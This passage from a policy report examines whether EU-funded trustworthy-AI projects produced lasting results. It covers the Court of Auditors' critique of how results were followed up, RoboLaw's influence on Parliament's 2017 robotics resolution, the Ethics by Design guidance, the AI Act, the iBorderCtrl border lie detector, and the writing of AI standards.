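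The EU grant could not have paid for all these people. Even if ELISE had spent a full €12 million on them alone, that would have been less than €28,000 each, about a year of a student's costs at best. Universities and other funders must have paid most of the salaries. ELISE more likely contributed by organising a common application process, joint supervision across borders and events where students met. These cost little per student and could considerably affect whom a student works with.

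The figure of 434 also covers everyone recruited, whether or not they graduated. The Commission had hoped that such programmes would keep researchers in Europe after their PhDs, and checking whether this happened would require a record of where they went. A count of how many chose to work on trustworthy AI would also be useful, because a machine-learning programme trains people for every part of the field.

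ELLIS also grew during the project, from 34 local units in 2022 to 41, and ELISE helped it create permanent committees for research, doctoral training, membership and fundraising. ELLIS has outlasted individual grants, but it has not had to manage without EU project money. ELSA and ELIAS, another network that builds on ELLIS, were already running when ELISE ended. ELSA's coordinators asked for at least one more year, and the Commission extended the project to August 2026. Fifteen more institutions joined after the extension, according to ELLIS's *ELSA Expands*. Angelov lists ELLIOT, a project on foundation models, among the follow-ups, along with a doctoral network then under negotiation.

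The International AI Doctoral Academy (AIDA), which the four networks and VISION founded, had 80 members, 160 lecturers, 243 students and 82 courses by the end of AI4Media. TAILOR's partners supported doctoral training by comparing their existing PhD programmes, drafting a joint curriculum and organising summer schools, according to TAILOR's list of deliverables. AI4Media's partners state in their final report that they ensured AIDA's future. The report covers only the period up to August 2024, when the grant ended, so it cannot show whether their arrangements worked.

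Other outputs are less organised. AI4Media's partners reported more than 110 pieces of open software and 45 datasets, and ELSA's members reported more than 60 pieces of software and tools. TAILOR's handbook was still online in May 2026. That version says the handbook will be consolidated in the project's second phase, but the project had ended almost two years earlier. ELSA's benchmark platform lost its original funding only in August 2026, and benchmarks need someone to run the servers, check submissions and replace tests that have become too easy.

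HumanE-AI-Net's most durable product may be a conference. The project and the Dutch Hybrid Intelligence Centre launched an annual meeting on collaboration between people and AI, first held in 2022. The project's coordinator, Paul Lukowicz, expected the meeting to continue after the grant, and the fourth edition was due in Pisa in June 2025. Registration fees can cover much of a conference's cost. TAILOR's Connectivity Fund had no such income, and its last deadline was in April 2024, according to AI4Europe's *TAILOR Connectivity fund*, four months before TAILOR ended.

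## Were the results used after the projects ended?

For most EU-funded AI projects, the Commission does not know whether anybody used the results afterwards. Under Horizon 2020, it stopped collecting data on a project's results when the project ended. The European Court of Auditors, which estimated the EU's spending on AI, also criticised this gap in Special Report 08/2024, *L'UE face au défi de l'intelligence artificielle* (2024).

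The auditors examined AI research in general, not just trustworthy AI. Their findings about follow-up still apply to XAI, TRUST-AI, XMANAI and TAILOR, which were all Horizon 2020 grants. Their findings about patents and products are harder to apply to research that aimed to make AI safer or easier to understand.

### What the auditors looked at

The auditors assessed how the Commission coordinated the EU's 2018 and 2021 AI plans, provided companies with capital and test facilities, and ran AI research under Horizon 2020 and the first years of Horizon Europe. They left out training and skills, and did not analyse the text of the EU's AI Act. They read the Commission's internal files, interviewed officials and surveyed 27 national authorities, 20 of which replied.

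The auditors examined ten completed Horizon 2020 projects on AI for the environment, smart mobility or industrial robotics to find out what happened to the research results, and visited the funding recipients of four. Ten projects are enough to show how officials handled follow-up, but too few to estimate how often AI research leads to a product, and the auditors do not give such a rate.

### Long plans and little follow-up

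Horizon 2020 projects needed a plan for using and spreading their results. The results could be used for further research, a product, a service or work on a technical standard. The auditors found that, throughout the ten projects, officials had checked that recipients were meeting these obligations. But the officials did not check whether anyone carried out the plans after the projects closed, when all the results are usually available. They also did not routinely learn whether a project had ultimately succeeded, because the grant agreements did not require recipients to tell them.

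From 2019 to 2022, the partners in one project developed cybersecurity for self-driving cars. Their plan for using the results grew from about eight pages in the proposal to 47 in the interim version and 117 in the final one. The project led to no commercial product, and at the time of the audit the Commission had no evidence that anyone had continued the work. The call was for innovation actions, so it is fair to judge the project by commercial results. The partners may have reused the knowledge within their own companies, but the Commission had no system for finding out.

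The European Court of Auditors contrasted this with the US National Science Foundation, which asks applicants only for a short plan for sharing their results, attached to the proposal. The comparison is loose because the auditors cite the foundation's guidance on data management plans, which cover storing and sharing data rather than selling a product. The example shows that a large funder can manage without 117-page plans, but the auditors give no figures on how often American grants lead to lasting use, so it doesn't show whether short plans work better.

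Results can also go unused because other EU-funded teams have no reason to adopt them. The VISION project, the European Institute of Innovation and Technology, and the Joint Research Centre (the Commission's research service) each produced a taxonomy of AI without coordinating. The Joint Research Centre published versions of its taxonomy in 2020 and 2021. A single agreed classification might have helped the Commission identify AI projects, which it found difficult.

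Outsiders had trouble finding results too. The Commission publishes them on two sites, CORDIS and the Innovation Radar, but the auditors found that users could not systematically filter either one for AI. Spin-offs, companies set up by researchers or students, are an important route to market for university research. The auditors pointed to complicated procedures and difficult ownership negotiations that discourage founders. The Commission had not studied how to make spin-offs easier to create across the member states.

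Follow-up could be weak even when a project succeeded commercially. A German company used an EU grant to upgrade software that helps programs, including AI programs, run better on complex hardware. An American company bought the German company in 2021, and the German company then told the EU it intended to transfer all its intellectual property to the new owner. The funding agency could object if the transfer would harm the EU's competitiveness or conflict with ethical principles or security. It did not object, but the auditors found its assessment incomplete. Barely half of the ten sampled projects had a clause that allowed such objections. The clause would do little to control open software such as LORE, which anyone in the world can download.

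### Why patents say little about research on trust

The Commission uses the number of patent applications as one of its main indicators for Horizon 2020. According to the European Court of Auditors, completed AI projects produced 0.65 applications per €10 million of EU funding, compared with 0.87 for the whole programme. The highest target, for the part of the programme on industrial leadership, was three per €10 million. The auditors concluded that the EU needed more applied AI research that could lead to commercial use.

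These figures depend heavily on what people count. According to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2024), which summarises its final evaluation of Horizon 2020, recipients reported nearly 4,000 applications for intellectual property rights, three-quarters of them for patents. Dividing about 3,000 patent applications by the programme's €75.6 billion gives 0.4 per €10 million, less than half the auditors' figure. One reason is that the auditors counted only completed projects, whereas 41% of projects were still running when the Commission evaluated the programme.

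Another possible reason is how older inventions are counted. The European Commission's *Ex-post evaluation of Horizon 2020* (2024) distinguishes "background" patents, such as those that participants filed before a project began, from "foreground" patents, which come from the project's own research. Counting both would credit the EU with inventions it did not pay for. The auditors took their figures for AI and for the whole programme from the Commission's data, so the gap between the two figures is probably more reliable than either figure alone.

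A low patent count is less worrying for tests of bias or robustness than for AI research intended for industry. Organisations clearly can patent AI methods, since they filed more than 30 times as many AI patents worldwide in 2021 as in 2015. But a patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, and a test for bias or robustness becomes more valuable as more people use it. If the Pisa group had patented LORE and charged for it, a consumer group might have found it harder to examine a bank's refusals.

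Researchers in this field also tend to publish quickly. Under European patent law, an invention must be new on the day of filing, so publishing a method first normally rules out a patent on it. Many outputs of the trust projects, such as TAILOR's handbook, ELSA's benchmarks and the ELLIS PhD programme, are not inventions.

Other measures capture more of this work, though none is enough alone.

| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
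|---|---|---|
| Patent applications | Someone sees commercial value in an invention | They leave out open software, benchmarks and guidance |
| Citations | Other researchers know the work | A paper may cite a method only to list or criticise it |
| Downloads | People or machines fetched the software | Automated systems may fetch the same package thousands of times |
| Updates after the grant | Someone still maintains the code | The developers may be its only users |
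| Named outside users | An organisation applies the result | Companies and authorities may not disclose what they use |

The Commission found that 10% of the scientific publications cited by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change came from FP7 and Horizon 2020. A similar count for trustworthy AI would require searching the documents of regulators, courts and standards bodies for citations of papers that acknowledge an EU grant.

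### What the Commission accepted and rejected

The auditors made five recommendations, two of which had several parts. Counting the parts separately, the European Commission accepted four and rejected four, an "unusually high number" of rejections according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024).

| Recommendation | Reply | Commission's reason or plan |
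|---|---|---|
| Reassess the EU's AI investment targets | Accepted | Generative AI had made the 2018 target useless as a benchmark |
| Agree on national AI investment targets | Rejected | Countries might duplicate work in popular areas and neglect others |
| Monitor the EU's AI plan regularly | Accepted | It would do this with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries |
| Assess whether small AI firms need their own capital scheme | Rejected | A new scheme could overlap with existing ones, reduce flexibility and raise costs |
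| Give small firms a single access point to AI facilities | Accepted | Regional digital innovation hubs would direct firms to the right facility |
| Tag AI support across the whole EU budget | Rejected | Tracking would burden recipients and governments |
| Set AI-specific targets and indicators | Rejected | AI changes too quickly, and existing indicators were sufficient |
| Support the use of results, for example by monitoring them after projects end | Accepted | It would send a questionnaire after the grant and improve its online marketplace for results |

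The Commission's refusal to set AI-specific indicators matters most for follow-up. The Commission argued that it already collected data on publications and patents, and that more reporting would burden recipients without clear benefits. The burden is real, especially for small firms. The Commission's argument about fast-changing technology is weaker, because it can ask whether anyone outside a project still uses its software even as AI changes. The Digital Europe Programme already had three AI indicators, which covered co-investment in test facilities, use of those facilities and the resulting uptake of AI.

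The questionnaire could fill much of the gap. The Commission planned to send it one to four years after a grant ended, to ask what recipients had done with their results, what was still under way and what they had abandoned. If the Commission combined the answers with the AI tags it already uses for Horizon Europe, it could report on AI projects without new indicators. Because recipients would be describing their own success, someone would need to check at least a sample of the answers. If recipients have not put their results to use a year after the grant ends, Horizon Europe also requires them to list those results on a public platform, which might help others find them.

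### Follow-up from 2024 to 2026

National governments responded to the audit in November 2024, when they adopted the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the Special Report No. 08/2024*. They partly agreed with both institutions. According to Agence Europe's *EU Council wants more investment in AI*, they asked the Commission to re-examine its indicators and consider whether AI needed its own indicators, but wanted more effort to go into using and selling results "rather than increasing the monitoring burden on beneficiaries".

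The Commission's follow-up plan will take years to produce evidence. A three-year project from the 2021 call on trustworthy AI that started in June 2022 would have ended in mid-2025 and would receive the Commission's questionnaire between mid-2026 and mid-2029. ELIAS, which runs until August 2027, would receive it between 2028 and 2031. The plan excludes Horizon 2020 projects because it covers only Horizon Europe.

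The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) also came too early to show whether anyone later used the results of three-year projects that began in mid-2022. It covers 2021 to 2024, and those projects could not have finished until mid-2025.

Technopolis Group, the consultancy that led a supporting study on digital and industrial research, found that Horizon Europe had moved from isolated technologies to cross-sector solutions, and that this had positioned Europe to maintain its leadership in areas such as AI. But it had reservations about how well the programme could adapt to rapid changes in technology.

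Europe could claim such a lead in the volume of AI research, but not in turning that research into companies. The EU produced more peer-reviewed journal articles on AI in 2022 than any other region, according to the European Court of Auditors. But applicants from Europe and Central Asia filed less than 4% of the world's AI patents in 2021, compared with about 17% from North America and 62% from East Asia and the Pacific. Science|Business reported that AI companies raised €55 billion in venture capital in the United States in 2023, €18 billion in China and €8 billion in the EU.

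The Commission's summary of its final evaluation of Horizon 2020 does not mention artificial intelligence. In digital research, the Commission highlights safe and user-friendly robotics. It says the programme contributed to breakthroughs in medical sciences, quantum mechanics, chemical engineering and composite materials, and that papers from the programme received twice as many citations as the world average. The Commission admits that Horizon 2020 did not fully close the gap between European research and innovations on the market, and lists the use of results among the areas for improvement. The auditors reached a similar conclusion about AI four months later.

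### Would it have happened without the grant?

The European Commission tested whether Horizon 2020 funding made a difference to companies by comparing those that received it with those that did not "despite high quality applications". Funded companies had on average 20% more growth in employment and 30% more in turnover and assets. If employment at a typical unfunded company stayed at 100, employment at a similar funded company would have grown to about 120.

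This is much better evidence than a list of success stories, because the unfunded companies also wanted to do research and had written good proposals. But it covers all subjects, and a company can grow even if nobody uses its research. It also leaves out the universities that did most of the work on explainability and robustness. The funded companies may also have been stronger than the unfunded ones, since "high quality" is a broad category. Funding every proposal that passed the quality threshold would have cost another €159 billion, more than twice the programme's budget.

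The Commission also estimates that each euro of cost will bring €5 in benefits by 2040. That figure covers the whole programme and relies partly on forecasts, so it is weak evidence about trustworthy AI.

Private investment is even weaker evidence that the results were used. The EU's two partnerships with industry on robotics and big data reported €4.8 billion in related private investment between 2014 and 2020, more than four times the €1.1 billion from Horizon 2020. However, the private total came from an anonymised survey, and the European Court of Auditors could not determine how reliable it was. Even if the total is accurate, robot makers would have invested in robots without EU funding.

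A stronger test, called regression discontinuity, compares applicants just above the funding line with those just below it. Suppose the money for a topic runs out at a score of 13 out of 15. A proposal with 13.5 gets a grant and one with 12.5 does not, but experts could easily have scored them the other way round. If many such pairs have very different results five years later, the grant is the most likely cause.

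For example, suppose a study follows 40 teams just above the funding line and 40 just below it. After five years, outside organisations use software from 12 of the funded teams and 8 of the unfunded ones. A funder who looked only at the funded teams would report 12 successes. The comparison suggests that 8 of them would have happened anyway and that the grants caused the other 4, raising the share of teams whose software is used from 20% to 30%.

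With so few teams, the difference could also be due to chance. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/40 + 0.2 × 0.8/40), or about 0.096, so the 95% margin is about 19 points either way. The true effect could range from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 29. With 400 teams on each side and the same success rates, the margin would fall to 6 points, and the study would show a real gain of between 4 and 16 points.

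Even the largest trust topic of 2021 attracted only 38 proposals, so a study would have to combine many topics and several years. Its estimate would also apply only to proposals near the funding cutoff. The best proposals might gain less from a grant, because the applicants could more easily find other money.

Consortia also complicate the study. A rejected consortium may break up, so researchers would have to follow each member separately, and some members may also belong to a consortium that won. Others will get a national grant or win EU money the next year. The study would then measure what an EU grant adds to the funding already available. Funders would find that useful to know, but it is a smaller effect than that of having money instead of none.

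The Commission already holds much of the information needed to compare funded and rejected applicants, because its research database covers proposals as well as funded projects. It does not have comparable results for both groups, since rejected applicants file no final reports. Researchers would need to look for both groups' results in papers, software repositories and company accounts, using the same rules for each and preferably without knowing which teams had been funded.

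## Did the research shape European law and ethics rules?

EU-funded researchers clearly influenced a 2017 European Parliament resolution on robots, and in 2021 they wrote the Commission's guidance on ethics in AI research. Neither text is binding. Their influence on the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, is much harder to find.

Projects often say that they "contributed to" a law, which can mean anything from drafting a paragraph to attending a workshop. Three questions help to separate these cases:

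- Is the project's wording or proposal in the text?
- Did the project's researchers draft the text, or advise the people who did?
- Would the text have been different without the project?

Matching wording is good evidence only if the project's version came first and the two texts do not share an earlier source. The third question is the hardest because nobody can rerun the drafting without the project. Successive drafts can help by showing which passages appeared after a researcher had argued for them.

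### RoboLaw's wording in the 2017 resolution

RoboLaw, the FP7 project on regulating robots, brought together lawyers, engineers and philosophers under the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa. The project cost €1.9 million, of which the Commission paid €1.4 million, according to Robohub's *Robot jurisprudence* (2014). The researchers released their guidelines on 22 September 2014 and presented them at the European Parliament two days later.

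Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robots and AI in January 2015. Mady Delvaux, the member responsible for the file, presented a draft resolution in May 2016, and Parliament adopted an amended version in February 2017. Parliament cannot propose EU laws, so it used the resolution to ask the Commission to propose them.

CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* for RoboLaw and the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) have several passages in common.

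| Subject | RoboLaw's final report | Parliament's resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Liability of robots | Robots cannot themselves be liable for harm under existing law | The same |
| Liability for fault | Makers, owners and users can be liable if the harm traces back to them and they could have foreseen and avoided it | The same, with operators added |
| Liability without fault | Possible, for example if a robot counts as a dangerous object or falls under product liability rules | Possible, with no examples |
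| Patents and copyright | "There are no legal provisions that specifically apply to robotics" | The same ten words |
| Surgeons who use robots | Special training, a final exam and a European certificate | Minimum professional requirements, with no mention of an exam or certificate |

Delvaux's 2016 draft of the European Parliament's *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* is even closer to RoboLaw's text. It includes both examples of liability without fault, in the same order. RoboLaw's report almost certainly came first, because it describes a 2015 journal issue as forthcoming.

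The best explanation for these similarities is that someone working on the draft used RoboLaw's text. Most of the passages only describe existing law, which two lawyers could independently describe in similar terms, but they would be unlikely to choose the same points, order and phrases so often.

One match concerns a proposal by Andrea Bertolini, a RoboLaw researcher, to change who is liable when a robot causes harm. Under fault-based rules, a pedestrian knocked over by a delivery robot has to show that someone was careless. Under strict liability, the pedestrian only has to prove the injury and that the robot caused it. Bertolini proposed a third option, called risk management, which places liability on whoever is best able to reduce the risk and deal with the consequences. For the delivery robot, that might be the company that plans its routes and can insure the whole fleet.

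In the 2016 draft, Delvaux wanted strict liability as the general rule and did not mention risk management. In the final resolution, Parliament asked the Commission to assess whether strict liability or risk management should apply. The resolution's description of risk management is almost identical to the one in the Sant'Anna School's *From RoboLaw Project to the New European Regulation*, including the quotation marks around "who acted negligently". The school's article is undated, but it says that the committee had yet to assess the proposal, so the passage probably came from Bertolini. It is unclear which member of Parliament proposed it.

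### How close the researchers were to the drafters

RoboLaw's researchers had good access to the people who wrote the resolution, though no record names them as its authors. Delvaux told Weng in an interview, *A European perspective on robot law* (2016), that RoboLaw's results "laid the cornerstone of our work in the European Parliament". She had learned about the project at a workshop in autumn 2014 and thought it would be a shame not to respond to it.

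The researchers themselves claimed more influence. According to the Sant'Anna School's *Dr. Bertolini will present his research on the Regulation of Robotics* (2016), Bertolini's appearance before the committee in September 2014 set off an intense debate that led Parliament to create its body on robots and AI. The school had an interest in making this claim, but the timing and Delvaux's account support it. According to the school's *Watch "RoboLaw* (2017), Parliament also called its video about the resolution "RoboLaw: Regulating robotics" and included interviews with Bertolini and RoboLaw's coordinator, Erica Palmerini.

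Bertolini also told the committee in April 2016 that Europe needed a robotics agency to develop technical standards, according to EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. The following month's draft called for an agency, but in the final version Parliament only asked the Commission to consider one.

Parliament might well have adopted a resolution on robots without RoboLaw. Members worried that the United States, Japan, China and South Korea were already acting, and they had other advisers, including Parliament's Scientific Foresight Unit, which helped write the ethical charter attached to the resolution. According to the European Parliament committee's report, the drafters of the charter's framework also consulted an unnamed European project on robotics and neuroscience, a description that fits RoboLaw badly because it was mainly a legal project. Without RoboLaw, though, the working group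 might have started later, and the passage on risk management would probably be missing.

Parliament did not follow RoboLaw's main advice on method. Bertolini and Palmerini set it out in a paper for the committee, published in Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues' *Upcoming Issues of EU Law* (2014). They argued that robots differ too much for a single set of rules, and that lawmakers should consider each application's effect on society and people's rights more than its ability to learn or act independently. They suggested adjusting insurance law for driverless cars and considering a no-fault scheme for robotic limbs. Parliament included separate passages on cars, drones, care robots and surgery, but it asked for a single liability law for robots and AI, mainly because robots were becoming more autonomous and better at learning.

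### Electronic persons and what became of them

The resolution became famous for the idea of "electronic persons", robots with a legal status of their own. A company, for example, is a non-human legal person that can own property, sign contracts and pay damages. RoboLaw's researchers noted that no country they had studied gave robots this status. In theory it could be created by lawmakers, who would have to decide how a robot could be registered, own property and be represented in court. Bertolini and Palmerini went slightly further in their 2014 paper, writing that liability rules for personal robots might justify treating the machine as a legal person, like a corporation.

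Delvaux's draft was bolder than either text. It listed electronic personhood among the options for the Commission to explore, with electronic persons having "specific rights and obligations". Parliament kept the option in the final version but limited it to "the long run" and removed the reference to rights. It also reversed the draft's principle that the more autonomous a robot was, the less responsibility other parties would have. Under the final version, greater autonomy meant more responsibility for the person who trained the robot, and Parliament added that for now a human must be responsible.

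Supporters saw electronic personhood as a practical tool. A commentary in Robohub's *The legal issues of robotics* calls it "purely functional", a way to make registration, insurance and management easier. Opponents feared that it would let manufacturers avoid responsibility. The European Parliament's *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study for the committee, advised against it.

Another option in the 2016 draft shows their concern most clearly. It would give a robot a compensation fund that limited claims for property damage. If a household robot with a €50,000 fund started a fire that caused €200,000 of damage, the victim could recover at most a quarter of the loss from the fund. The draft set no such limit for injuries.

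The Commission did not take up the idea of electronic personhood. Its AI strategy of April 2018 did not mention it, and in October 2020 Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive on AI liability that would have made it easier for victims to prove their case, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Some of the resolution's other concerns reached EU law. A new product liability directive adopted in 2024 treats software as a product and covers goods placed on the market after 9 December 2026. This addresses one of the gaps Parliament had described, though many other lawyers and consumer groups had also pointed it out. The EU has not created a robotics agency or a general insurance requirement for robots. RoboLaw helped put liability for robots on Parliament's agenda and supplied some of the wording, but most of its proposals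 did not become law.

### Ethics by design for research projects

SHERPA and SIENNA, the two Horizon 2020 ethics projects, contributed more directly to an official document. SHERPA's *Ethics by Design* warned that researchers in EU programmes knew too little about AI ethics and that the EU might fund harmful projects as a result. It recommended that the Commission create training and guidelines for Horizon Europe.

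Dainow and Brey wrote the guidelines *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) at the Commission's request. Both had worked on SIENNA's version of the Ethics by Design method, which improved on SHERPA's earlier version. The reviewers included Bernd Stahl, SHERPA's coordinator, and Commission staff.

The idea is to deal with ethical problems while building a system instead of trying to fix them afterwards. The method has five layers, from abstract to specific:

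1. Principles, such as fairness.
2. Requirements that a system must meet to respect each principle.
3. Guidelines that say what developers should do at each stage.
4. The development method that a team already uses, to which it fits the guidelines.
5. Particular tools, such as a standard form that describes a dataset and its weaknesses.

For the third layer, Dainow and Brey divide development into six phases, which a team can repeat or reorder. The table applies these phases to software that decides on personal loans.

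| Phase | What the team does | Loan software |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Compares the system's purpose with the principles and consults people it will affect | The bank asks consumer groups which uses of personal data they would accept |
| Requirements | Assesses the risks and plans who will do what | The bank rules out models that cannot explain each refusal |
| High-level design | Plans the main parts, including those needed for ethical reasons | The designers add a decision log and a notice to applicants |
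| Data | Collects, checks and cleans the data | The team checks whether past records include enough young applicants |
| Detailed development | Builds the working system | Programmers give staff a way to overrule the software |
| Testing | Tests and evaluates the system | Testers compare refusal rates for men and women with similar finances |

The requirements depend on what is at stake. Dainow and Brey say that loan software must be able to explain every decision, but a program that manages appointments needs less transparency. A project with an unacceptable aim should not go ahead, however well the team builds the system.

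The guidance has six principles instead of the expert group's seven requirements. It places human oversight under the principle on accountability and drops the separate heading for technical robustness and safety. Parts of that requirement remain elsewhere, for instance in rules on data security and workplace safety.

Applicants to Horizon Europe do not have to use the method, although many of its requirements contain the word "MUST" in capitals. The text carries a disclaimer that it is not official EU guidance. The editing was also less careful than usual for an official document. The section on privacy still contains two remarks that appear to be comments on a draft, including a question about whether to add requirements on data trusts.

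The guidance may still have some force in practice, because the Commission reviews the ethics of the projects it funds. Applicants can use the method to show that they comply. Dainow and Brey also write that if a team considers a requirement technically impossible, that requirement's importance will be a factor in whether the project is approved. This gives applicants a good reason to follow the guidance despite its disclaimer.

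SHERPA and SIENNA easily pass the first two parts of the test. The third is less certain. The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021), dated eight months before the guidance, already included a section on AI, so the Commission would probably have published some advice anyway. It could have relied on ALTAI, the expert group's assessment list, which it strongly encouraged grant holders to use until the AI Act took effect, according to its *Artificial intelligence*. But a method organised by development phase would probably not have existed without the two projects.

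This kind of influence is also easier to achieve than influence on a law, because the Commission paid for the research, asked for the guidance and was free to publish it without a vote. SHERPA's partners tried to spread the method. *Ethics by Design and Research Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (Jansen, Henschke and colleagues, 2021) described ways to teach it to researchers. It is unknown whether the guidance changed any project. Researchers could test this by comparing ethics reviews from before and after 2021 and counting how many projects changed their data, design or aims.

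### From the expert group to the AI Act

The AI Act clearly draws on the 2019 guidelines. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, nine months after the expert group published ALTAI. The Commission wrote in the memorandum attached to its proposal that the minimum requirements derived from the guidelines and that more than 350 organisations had tested them. This testing took place during the 2019 trial of the assessment list.

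Parliament and the member states adopted the law in 2024. Its strictest duties, apart from outright bans, apply to "high-risk" systems in areas such as recruitment, credit and border control. Most of the expert group's requirements have a counterpart among these duties.

| 2019 guidelines | AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to understand, overrule and stop the system |
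| Technical robustness and safety | The system must be suitably accurate, robust and secure |
| Privacy and data governance | Developers must check training data for errors, gaps and bias |
| Transparency | Developers must explain the system's abilities and limits to the organisations that use it |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Developers must look for bias in data, and some users must assess the effect on fundamental rights |
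| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly left to voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Developers must keep technical documentation and automatic logs |

The Commission adapted much of the law's structure from EU product safety law, in which manufacturers show that a product meets set requirements before they sell it. The guidelines did not supply that structure. The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, came later, during the negotiations. Without the expert group, the EU would probably still have regulated AI, but the list of duties might have been different.

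Only the influence of funded projects on the group or the law counts as a result of the framework programmes, not the group's own influence. Fredrik Heintz, a member of the group, later coordinated TAILOR. But TAILOR started in September 2020, after the group had finished both the guidelines and ALTAI, so the network cannot have shaped them. The influence ran mainly in the other direction, from the guidelines to TAILOR's handbook and the Commission's call topics.

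The Commission's 2021 proposal already required high-risk systems to withstand adversarial examples. ELSA, whose members work on this problem, began more than a year later, so it could not have prompted the requirement either. By 2021, researchers around the world had been publishing on adversarial examples for years, so officials did not need an EU project to learn about them.

It is harder to tell whether the research shaped the rules on explainability, because some of the officials or advisers may have read the Pisa group's 2018 survey. Under the final law, people can ask for a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in certain decisions about them. Lawmakers did not name LORE or any other method, and a bank could meet the duty with a readable model or a well-informed employee.

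SHERPA and SIENNA were active while the Commission was preparing the AI Act, and both made recommendations to policymakers. However, the Commission received more than 1,200 responses to its 2020 public consultation on AI, and many of them asked for similar things. The AI Act has no known textual match with a project comparable to RoboLaw's. Funded researchers may have had a diffuse influence through meetings, papers and former students, but the available evidence can neither confirm nor exclude it. Counting citations would not settle the question, because laws rarely cite research papers, but searching for project results in the studies and consultation responses behind the proposal might.

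### iBorderCtrl, a lie detector from the same programme

While SHERPA and SIENNA studied the ethics of AI, Horizon 2020 also funded iBorderCtrl, an automated lie detector project. It ran from September 2016 to August 2019 with about €4.5 million from the EU. The project's partners wanted to speed up checks at the EU's external borders and planned trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia.

The system worked in two stages. Before the trip, travellers would upload their documents and answer questions from an animated border guard while a webcam filmed them. Software looked for small facial movements that its developers associated with lying, and the result contributed to a risk score. At the border, a guard would see the score and could question high-risk travellers more closely. The guard also had conventional tools, such as fingerprint and document checks.

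In an early test by the project's researchers, 32 people answered questions honestly or lied, and the software classified about three-quarters of them correctly. When a reporter for The Intercept tried the system in 2019 and answered truthfully, it classified 4 of 16 answers as false.

An accuracy of 75% would be far too low for border checks. Suppose 100,000 people cross and 100 of them are lying about something important. The software would catch 75 of the liars, but it would also flag a quarter of the 99,900 honest travellers, or 24,975 people. Only about 1 in 334 flagged travellers would be lying. Guards could clear the others with a second check, but the system would then add to the guards' work. More fundamentally, psychologists have not found facial movements that reliably reveal lying.

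In November 2018, Patrick Breyer, a German politician who later became a member of the European Parliament, asked for the project's documents, including those about its ethics and legality. The Research Executive Agency, which managed the grant, withheld much of the material to protect the partners' commercial interests, and Breyer took the agency to court.

In December 2021, the EU's General Court decided partly in Breyer's favour. It found that the agency had not dealt with his request for documents on the project's authorisation, and had withheld some general legal and ethical material without showing that commercial interests required this. But the court let the agency keep information about the technology confidential. It did not accept that the public interest in debating such research outweighed the partners' interests, partly because the project had to publish results. Breyer appealed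 for wider access, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2023.

iBorderCtrl had not escaped ethics review. Horizon 2020 applicants had to assess their own projects, and outside experts checked those with ethical issues. iBorderCtrl had an ethics adviser and had to hand in reports on ethics, and its trials used volunteers. Reviews of this kind are good at protecting the people in a study. They are less suited to asking whether anyone should build the product, or what would happen if governments used it on millions of travellers who could not easily refuse. Secrecy made this worse, because outsiders could not read the full ethical assessment while the project was running.

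Horizon Europe's ethics form has a separate section on AI, which Horizon 2020's did not. Even so, the 2021 guidance probably would not have stopped iBorderCtrl. A reviewer could object that the system threatened travellers' dignity or treated some groups unfairly. The partners could answer that a human guard made the final decision, that participants had consented and that they would test for bias. The most obvious objection is that the software was often wrong, but accuracy falls under technical robustness, the only requirement that did not keep its own heading in the guidance.

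The AI Act does not ban lie detectors at borders either. It prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but classes border lie detectors as high-risk. Authorities may use them if the systems meet the requirements for that category. The EU has since postponed those requirements.

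## Did the research shape technical standards?

The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems partly because the technical standards that explain how to meet those duties were late. Framework-programme money has helped pay some of the experts who are writing the standards. But there is no documented case so far of methods such as LORE or PREMAP, which came from trustworthy-AI projects, becoming part of those standards.

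Lawmakers wrote the duties in general terms. They required high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust, for example, but did not specify how developers should measure either. Since 1985 the EU has left such details to European standards, as the European Commission explained to the European Ombudsman. A company that follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal gets a "presumption of conformity", so authorities assume it meets the duties the standard covers. A company can use its own method instead, but then has to show that the method is good enough. A research group whose test became part of a harmonised standard could therefore influence companies that had never read its papers.

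### Who writes the standards

Most of the work takes place in JTC 21, a committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. These two private organisations consist of national standards bodies from 34 countries, according to Euronews (2025). A standard normally goes through six steps:

1. The Commission requests standards for particular duties. It did so in 2023, before the AI Act became law, and amended the request in 2025.
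2. Experts in a working group write a draft, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.
3. The national bodies collect comments on the draft and vote on it, a stage known as the enquiry.
4. They hold a formal vote on the revised text.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
6. The Commission checks that it reflects the law and, if so, cites it in the Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

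Hundreds of experts take part, according to Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, a group that promotes AI standards. In a letter, the European Commission (2025) named several organisations with expertise in fundamental rights among the participants, including the trade union confederation ETUC, the children's rights group 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. Seven Commission officials attend as observers. They explain the law to the experts but cannot vote and do not write the text.

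No public list shows who employs the experts who write the standards, so outsiders cannot count how many came from EU-funded projects. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained that a few large companies dominated the process. In 2025 it asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, and the Commission replied that it had no documents listing them. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

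### How research can reach the committee

A project partner can join JTC 21 as a national expert and contribute the project's results. A consortium can also apply for a formal liaison, which lets it follow the committee's work and comment, but not vote. Interested organisations can also negotiate a workshop agreement, which CEN or CENELEC publishes. Workshop agreements are quicker to produce than standards because the national bodies do not vote on them, but they give no presumption of conformity. A committee may later turn one into a standard.

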